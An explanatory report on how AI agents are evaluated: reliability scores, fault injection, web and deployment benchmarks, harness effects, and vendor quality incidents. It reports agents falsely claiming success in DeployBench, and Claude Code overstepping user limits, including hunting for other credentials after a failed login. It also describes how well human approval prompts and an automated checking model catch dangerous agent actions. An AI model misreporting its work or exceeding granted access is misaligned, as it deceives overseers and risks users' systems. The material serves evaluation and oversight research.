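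Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. These reports come from the shop's first weeks, too early to show whether the prediction was right.

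## Stable test environments and live systems

In τ-bench's shop, the database responds to every request, its fields keep their names, and its information is always up to date. In a real company, a request can time out, a supplier can change its data format overnight, and a price list can be a week old. Some researchers add such disturbances to a stable test to measure how much they reduce agents' performance. Others test agents on live websites, or on software that nobody has set up for them.

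### The same task five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and calculations, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the grader's key. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions and then again with three kinds of disturbance:

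- **Tool failures.** One tool call in five ran into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Renamed fields and new formats.** For example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- **Reworded prompts.** GPT-4o rewrote the instructions the way a hurried person types, with typos and abbreviations, but kept all the information.

The five undisturbed runs give a measure called outcome consistency. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, then

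outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it solves half the time counts as 0. The erratic agent from the pass^k example, with p = 0.9 on every task, scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The steady agent has the same overall success rate but scores 1, because it always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth.

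An agent that failed every task would also score 1 on outcome consistency, although its pass^k would be zero, so the score means little without the success rate. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, because it would solve many tasks all five times by chance.

For each disturbance, robustness is the success rate with the disturbance divided by the success rate without it, capped at 1. The team also asked agents after each task how confident they were, and had a language model check the records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

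The table uses the latest scores from Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that the same team maintains.

| Score | What it measures | Four most accurate agents | Other eleven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Same result in repeated runs | 0.81–0.87 | 0.55–0.80 |
| Resource consistency | Similar cost and time in repeated runs | 0.74–0.81 | 0.68–0.80 |
| Fault robustness | Success despite tool failures | 0.95–1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
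| Structural robustness | Success despite renamed fields and new formats | 0.98–1.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Success despite rewording | 0.84–0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.80–0.93 | 0.36–0.89 |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.94–0.99 | 0.67–0.97 |

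Even with an outcome consistency of 0.85, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 16% to 23% of tasks. With five runs per task, a task with mixed results scores 0.36 if the runs split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Rewording prompts lowered most agents' success rates more than tool failures or new formats did. The most accurate agent has a success rate of 80.0% and a prompt robustness of 0.90, so its success rate would fall to about 72% if users typed carelessly. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents can handle real technical faults but have trouble with reworded prompts.

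The contrast is partly due to how the team simulated tool failures. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. With faults in 20% of calls, the agent would see an error in only about 2% of them. Fault robustness near 1 therefore shows mainly that automatic retries hide most short failures from the agent.

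### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The paper's main claim is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Its overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

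Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than the raw ranges suggest, because the two scales aren't directly comparable. Robustness is measured relative to an agent's own success rate, so even the weakest agent scores 0.92 on it and starts with a high overall reliability score. It is fairer to compare how far agents fall short of a perfect score. The most accurate agent fails about three quarters fewer tasks than the least accurate one, and falls about half as far short of perfect reliability.

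Overall reliability also isn't independent of accuracy. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between the two is about 0.92. Much of this comes from predictability, which the team calculates as

1 − the average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a score equal to its success rate. It would therefore become more "predictable" just by solving more tasks, without learning anything about its own limits. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the highest and lowest overall scores.

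Outcome consistency is better among the most accurate agents, although some of that improvement follows almost automatically from their higher success rates. On average, the four most accurate agents score hardly better than the rest on discrimination and prompt robustness. The agent with the highest success rate has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which of its answers are wrong. A company that wanted to send only doubtful cases to a person couldn't use that agent's confidence to select them.

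The newest results support the claim more strongly on GAIA than on τ-bench. Princeton HAL added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, all clearly more accurate than earlier versions. Reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The newest model on the tracker dates from May 2026, so the tracker can't show whether the pattern has continued since.

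Errors in the tests also distorted some of these scores. Agents looked more overconfident on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 clean ones, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer loses points when the answer key is wrong. On GAIA, agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, and they often went directly to websites with copies of the whole answer key. The team also corrected its formula for outcome consistency. The preprint's version gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as an even split, whereas they now score 0.36.

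### Faults without an error message

About 90% of the tool failures in the Princeton study were timeouts, server errors and other faults that return an error message. None returned an outdated value that looked normal. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested both kinds of fault. Its software records everything an agent's tools return during a normal run, then repeats the run with one of those responses changed, so any new mistake can be traced to the change.

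Five combinations of model and harness each ran through ten scenarios for every type of fault. The tool faults were timeouts, server errors, refused permissions, and renamed or missing fields. The data faults were outdated values, contradictory answers from two tools, answers to a different question, and empty results without an error message. An agent passed if it noticed the problem and said so, instead of inventing a result or treating the bad data as reliable.

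| Model | Tool failures passed (of 40) | Data faults passed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in either of two harnesses | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |

Overall, agents passed 92% of the scenarios with tool failures and 47.5% of those with data faults. In one scenario, a user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The tool would normally return about 1.43 billion, for 2024, but the test replaces this with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labeled with its year. Llama and both versions of Gemini presented the old figure as current. DeepSeek noted that the census was out of date and added a United Nations estimate for 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini also gave a 2024 figure.

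An online shop could make the same mistake with a price or a stock level, and neither the agent nor the customer would see an error. Many benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem either, because their data is correct and trusting it doesn't lower an agent's score.

Mazumder and Lia then tried to fix Llama's mistakes by changing the software around it. Automatic retries raised its passes to ten out of ten for timeouts, server errors and refused permissions. The result for permissions is artificial, because the test removes the fault on the second attempt, while a real system would probably refuse again. With outdated data, Llama passed three or four scenarios out of ten whichever fix they used. A retry can't help because the tool returns the same old value. The agent or its harness would have to check dates or compare the answer with a second source.

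The gap between the two kinds of fault is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Before any fix, Llama passed eight scenarios with server errors in the first experiment and five in the second, so differences of two or three scenarios may be chance. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis. All the models except DeepSeek V4 Pro are old or small. Some of the scoring is also stricter than it sounds, since an agent that picks the right one of two contradictory values fails if it doesn't mention the conflict.

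### Web agents and the sites that change under them

Agents that browse the web have to work on websites that change. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. When people judged the results, most agents did far worse than on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. OpenAI's Operator reached 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web, according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Wizwand's collection of published scores, *Web Navigation on WebVoyager (test)*, lists 87% for OpenAI's web agent on WebVoyager. Many of the other agents did no better on Online-Mind2Web than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024 that solved 30.7% of the tasks.

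WebVoyager and the new benchmark both use live websites, so the 26-point difference doesn't measure the effect of moving from a test environment to the real web. The new benchmark also has different tasks on more sites, and its results came from a fresh human evaluation instead of earlier reports. The comparison therefore shows mainly that WebVoyager scores didn't carry over to another set of live tasks.

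Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen steeply. In March 2026, Browser Use, a company that sells web agents, claimed 97% for its own product on all 300 tasks. Its chart gives 86% for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Browser Use judged the results with an agent it had built, and Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* warns that scores can depend heavily on whether the grader is a person, the benchmark's own automatic judge or another program. For that reason, the OSU NLP Group, which developed the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation. Browser Use's chart gives Operator 61%, the same as in the 2025 human evaluation, so it may mix results from different judges.

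An independent check would help, but Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard has stopped adding new models while the team concentrates on reliability. The rise from 61% to 97% probably reflects a lot of real progress, but it is unknown how much of that rise a new round of human judging would confirm.

A live test can also make an agent look worse than it is. *WebFovea* (2026), published in October, tested an agent on 100 public tasks from *WebRetriever*, a benchmark released in July. The agent answered about 55 correctly, counting the best result from any version. For 13 tasks, the benchmark's reference answer was out of date or used another definition, such as the warming effect of a gas over 20 years instead of 100. Another 16 tasks used websites that the team couldn't reach from its network. Without those 29 tasks, the agent's score would be roughly 55 of 71, or 77%. This is an estimate,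 because some tasks had more than one problem and the 55 is a best case.

*WebFovea* suggests storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot, which would let graders see whether the page has changed. Site changes also make it hard to compare agents tested at different times. *CAP* (2026), which tested eight agents on live sites, warns that its scores will drift as the sites change, even if the agents stay the same. If an agent scores lower in August than in March, the site may have changed its layout or removed a feature that the task relied on.

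Some websites block agents. WebVoyager was meant to avoid sites with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), this is becoming difficult because sites such as Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes show CAPTCHAs or deny access to suspected programs. Some studies count a blocked attempt as the agent's failure, while others don't report how they handled blocked attempts, so their success rates aren't comparable.

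*Emergence WebVoyager* argues that a fair comparison should minimise the effect of blocking, and that nobody should expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own. That makes sense for comparing models, since a CAPTCHA may appear for one agent and not for the next. In deployment, however, a customer still doesn't get their groceries if the shop blocks the agent. Developers could report both the success rate on all attempts and the rate on attempts that reached the site.

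Logins add a difficulty that none of these figures measures separately. A public benchmark can't easily give every tester an account with a saved address and a payment card, but users may want an agent to order from one. The site may also require a code from the user's phone, and a wrong click can cost money.

*TimeWarp* (2026) gives a practical reason for keeping some tests off the live web. Websites often take years to change in important ways, so measuring how agents handle those changes would mean repeating the same experiment for years while the correct answers also changed. A controlled copy of a website lets researchers change the page and keep the answer fixed, but it includes only the changes its builders thought of.

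### Setting up new software

SWE-bench gives agents programs that are already set up to run. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether agents can do the setup themselves, using 136 small applications written for the benchmark. The agent receives an application's code and a list of requirements, and has to write or repair the configuration files that start the application's services, connect them and monitor their health.

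The grader discards the system the agent leaves running and rebuilds everything from the submitted files, so a service the agent started by hand earns no credit. The rule reflects a real danger, because a system that depends on an unrecorded manual step may not come back after the next restart.

Seven models solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks. Of the 313 failed attempts, 52 didn't build. The largest group, 110, built correctly, but the services didn't start properly or kept crashing. Another 97 started but didn't behave as required, and 54 broke some other requirement, such as a ban on storing passwords in readable form. The agents hit a step or time limit in about a third of the failures, so higher limits might have raised the scores.

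On average, agents solved 82.0% of the tasks where they had to repair a broken configuration and 51.3% of those where they had to write a new one. The two groups consist of different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much an existing configuration helps. Ding and colleagues also made the broken configurations by inserting faults into working ones, and a configuration broken this way is easier to deal with than a system that has grown untidy over many years.

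Supervision may help as well. One junior engineer working with Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23 of 25 tasks, while the model alone solved 18. The engineer used Claude Code, a better-equipped harness than the benchmark's, so the difference can't be attributed to supervision alone. With only one participant and 25 tasks, it could also be due to chance.

### Setting up old software

Old software brings problems that newly written applications don't have. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 research papers published between 2008 and 2025, along with their code and an almost empty computer. For each paper, the agent had to install everything needed to run one experiment, and a hidden grader then ran a short version of that experiment.

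The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks and the weakest, GPT-5.4-Mini, on 7.8%. The grader first ran a general check for crashes, missing components and similar errors, then checked for the results that the particular experiment should produce. Of the 181 failed runs, 99 (54.7%) passed the general check. With that check alone, the five models would have had an average success rate of 68% instead of 29%.

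The agents made a similar mistake when they tested their own work. In 102 of the failed runs, the agent stopped on its own, and in 60 of those it reported success. One agent had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It declared the job done after a small piece of the code worked on a toy example, but the experiment from the AdaLoRA paper couldn't start because a package was missing. Wang and colleagues also count 32 reports of partial success as mismatches with the grader, which seems harsh, since those agents admitted that something was unfinished.

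Ten of the tasks use code released between 2011 and 2018 and not updated since 2020. Agents succeeded in 20% of runs on these and 31% of runs on the others, but with only ten old tasks, this difference could easily be chance. Five of the ten needed changes to work with current software, compared with three of the 41 newer tasks, and the age of the code did cause problems in individual cases.

One of them is SILT, a key-value store from 2011. It relies on parts of a programming library that newer versions no longer contain, so it doesn't compile on a current system. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the simpler incompatibilities, gave up on the rest and correctly reported that the job was only partly done. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line replacement for the missing parts and changed eight other files, after which SILT passed the grader's checks.

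Neither benchmark tests agents on old business software, such as a decades-old payroll system whose programmers have retired. DeployBench comes closer, but each of its tasks includes public code and a paper that explains it, and Wang and colleagues left out any software they couldn't get to run themselves. An undocumented payroll system could be much harder, but its owner may have staff who remember how it works and can answer the agent's questions. The 20% could therefore be too high or too low for such systems.

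## One model in two harnesses: ARC-AGI-3 and shipped coding agents

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. The harnesses differed mainly in how much the model could remember from one move to the next. Companies that use an agent also depend on its harness, which the developer can change after the tests.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

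ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

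The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets too long, this harness replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

In July, OpenAI had tried both features with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retained reasoning and compaction together raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each change.

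ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
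| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The two published headline scores come from different reasoning effort levels. At the same level, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. More reasoning seems to have partly made up for the lost memory in the Standard harness, although the model scored higher there with no reasoning than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this exception. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every effort level.

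In the last row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by 61.5 points. The handling of the conversation history may therefore account for much of the gain, but only testing each feature separately could confirm this.

### Which score describes the model

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. It also believes an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI prefers evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction, because it trains its models that way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex.

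The Standard score depends partly on how well the model performs without a memory it had in training, so it doesn't measure the model alone. A shared interface may also suit some models better than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude.

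The Provider Adapter is closer to what a company gets when it uses Codex. A company that builds its own harness and discards the model's reasoning between steps may get a result closer to Standard. Retaining reasoning also doesn't seem to give the model an unfair advantage over the human testers, who could remember their thinking from the previous move.

Code tools are harder to justify when comparing a model with people. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze-like game, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize regards PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

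OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many press reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

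The Next Web's title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%, so the stronger model must have contributed to Astra's result, although Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on a separate set. But Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 in the developers' own harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's. If independently confirmed, this would show that Astra isn't the only model whose score depends so heavily on the harness. For now this is a vendor's claim, and the two scores may not cover the same games.

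### Budgets, retries and instructions

A harness also limits time and compute, which can cause unfinished work to be counted as failure. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired coding benchmark, Dan and colleagues gave each attempt 50 minutes and then graded whatever patch existed. Gemini 3.8 Flash timed out in 78 attempts, but 65 of those patches passed. If the harness had counted every timeout as a failure, the model's score would have been about ten points lower.

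METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that a larger budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. The model initially had 8 million tokens. Its score in Claude Code was still rising near that limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million.

The connection to the model sometimes fails, and without retries, a network problem could end a run and count against the model. METR had to add retries for timed-out requests to its versions of Claude Code and Codex.

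A harness's system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, can affect how an agent works even when the task stays the same. The prompts in Claude Code and Codex both include instructions to use to-do lists for long tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to reopen items it had already ticked off, but a single run is weak evidence that the list caused the mistake.

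Some prompts assume a person is present. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to do more work "if you want", although nobody was there to answer. Such an offer can be useful to someone using the agent at work, but in an automated test the agent would do better to keep going.

### Comparisons on coding tasks

METR mainly wanted to know whether the companies' own coding harnesses would make agents look better than its general-purpose ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest several actions before each step, and other copies choose the best.

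METR then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably somewhat worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant. METR had paired each model with whichever of METR's two harnesses seemed to suit it better, which made the comparison harder for the commercial products. It also used GPT-5 instead of the version made for Codex. METR didn't expect that version to more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could change the ranking of the harnesses.

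Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The simplest of their three harnesses, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't limit how long a command can run.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
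| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the only statistically significant difference is between Kimi's results in Pi and OpenCode. Part of that difference comes from a fault in the set-up. Both harnesses made agents use a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one in the grader. The grader crashed after an agent had rebuilt certain components with that version. Those crashes made Kimi fail five tasks in Pi and two in OpenCode. If Kimi would otherwise have passed all seven, the gap would shrink from 1.7 points to about 1.2.

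Token use varied more. Kimi used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, so a company could halve its token use by switching to Pi, with almost no loss of accuracy. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness, so the saving doesn't apply to all models.

Dan and colleagues calculate that the harness explains only 0.3% of the variation between solved and failed attempts, and the choice of model only 2.7%. Both figures are small because these models solve most of the tasks in any harness, so a better harness can't add many points. The effect is easier to see in the failures of the weakest model, Inkling, which failed almost twice as many tasks in Pi as in OpenCode.

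The coding results are consistent with the huge gap on ARC-AGI-3. In Dan and colleagues' study, every model could take into account a million tokens of text at once (its context window), so the harnesses seldom had to drop earlier work. The ARC games depend on remembering rules discovered many moves earlier, and the Standard harness removes much of that memory. This suggests that the choice between adequate harnesses often matters little, but a harness that lacks a function the model relies on can ruin the model's score.

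AM-Bench shows larger differences on everyday computer tasks. When instructions were incomplete, Huang and colleagues found that average success rates ranged from 16.2% to 22.2% across the four harnesses and from 13.6% to 24.8% across the five models. The best harness depended on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points.

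The ranking of harnesses also depended on the measure. Codex had the highest average success, but NullClaw had the highest pass^3, succeeding three times in a row on 12.1% of tasks compared with 9.7% for Codex. NullClaw also asked users for clarification far more often, but got no answers. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would have overtaken Codex on average success if agents had received the information they asked for. The test may therefore understate how well NullClaw would do with a user who answers its questions.

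### Server faults in August 2025

A company that chooses its model and harness carefully can still get worse results later, because the model runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

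A small share of faulty requests can affect many users because an agent makes many requests. If each has an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in 45 requests is 1 − 0.992^45, or about 30%. The actual errors weren't independent, because once a user's request had reached the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than others.

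The second fault occasionally made the model choose very unlikely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The third fault came from software that prepares the model to run on Google's TPU chips. It sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration, depending on details such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

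Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Random variation also makes small faults hard to detect. If an agent normally solves 80% of 500 tasks and a fault ruins one run in a hundred, its score falls by 0.8 points, while the standard error from chance is about 1.8 points. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem.

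Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also said it never lowers quality because of high demand. In its postmortem, Anthropic attributed the users' reports entirely to these faults but didn't estimate how much less work users got done.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, three changes to the Claude Code product caused a second wave of complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the changes didn't affect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the API that other programs use to access the model. Someone who tested the same model through the API could therefore have found nothing wrong.

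The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users noticed the difference, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

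The second change resembled the loss of memory on ARC-AGI-3. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It meant to do this once, when the user returned. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive". An ordinary benchmark run would not trigger this bug, because the agent does not sit idle for an hour.

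On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. According to LeadDev, it set a limit of 25 words between tool calls. The instruction reduced coding quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports a 3% drop in tests that Anthropic ran after the complaints. This figure comes from a minor news site and doesn't cover the other two changes, so it is weak evidence of the total loss.

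Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its employees' own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, which made the complaints look like normal variation. A benchmark score from February would not have described the product customers were using in April, even under the same model name.

### Approval prompts

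Many harnesses can require a person's approval before the agent acts, but automatic benchmarks usually leave this safeguard out. Claude Code used to require approval for each file change and shell command by default, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. The 93% approval rate that Ji and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a newer figure of 97%.

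Most commands are harmless and users should approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. Users do look critically at some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

An experiment in the August article tests their attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that it was a coding study. In each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

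The testers may have been less careful than developers would be with a company's database, because they worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article promotes auto mode, in which a language model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

If real users are nearly this inattentive, approval prompts would prevent few of the mistakes that agents make in tests without such prompts. In UnderSpecBench, the benchmark with vague requests, Claude Code overstepped its limits in 27.0% of runs. A person who caught 13.6% of these cases would reduce that rate only to about 23%. Real users might recognise a wrong branch or server that a tester wouldn't know, but many of the benchmark's oversteps are less obvious than the commands in the experiment.

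Many users have switched off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. A test in which a careful person approves each step would therefore not represent typical use of Claude Code either.

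On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence what it approves. The rules cover behaviour like that in the PocketOS case, such as searching for other credentials after a failed login.

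In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the check let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

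Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have had different tasks and habits. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when a change to production systems could do serious damage.

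## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: tests built from paid work

In February 2026, the best model scored 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional office work, while the best agent scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two. Both are deployment-grounded evaluations, which take their tasks, users or standard of success from real work. Both are also meant to measure work of economic value, so the 70-point gap between their top scores needs an explanation.

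### Office tasks and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a customer's request and a price list. For each task, the agent receives the full context in a single prompt, often with reference files, and cannot ask questions.

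The Remote Labor Index comes from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought finished projects from freelancers on the job marketplace Upwork, paying an average of $41 for each project's brief, input files and result. In one project, the agent gets photos of a pair of earbuds and has to produce a 3D model and five animations. The freelancer took 60 hours to do this. Here too, the agent can't ask the client anything.

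| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical results | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, audio, designs |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work |
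| Time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

### Preferred work and acceptable work

GDPval's judges compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, although they can sometimes recognise a model by its style. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. On the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

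Acceptance seems like the easier standard, since a client might be satisfied with a logo slightly worse than a professional's. GDPval provides some evidence of how much this could matter. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they considered about 29% of its results unfit for use and 23% better than the professional's work. Nearly half were acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so by this estimate no more than about 18% of all its results were unfit for use. Clients would probably reject more than that, because the examples given of unfit or "bad" work were rambling nonsense and irrelevant answers, and a client might also send back work that was merely mediocre.

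If GDPval counted all acceptable work as a success, its scores would be higher and the gap between the benchmarks would be wider. The two standards are closer than they sound, because the Remote Labor Index also requires work that meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did. Brand and Burnham consider GDPval's combined wins and ties the closest equivalent to that standard. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the projects and in how the agents were set up.

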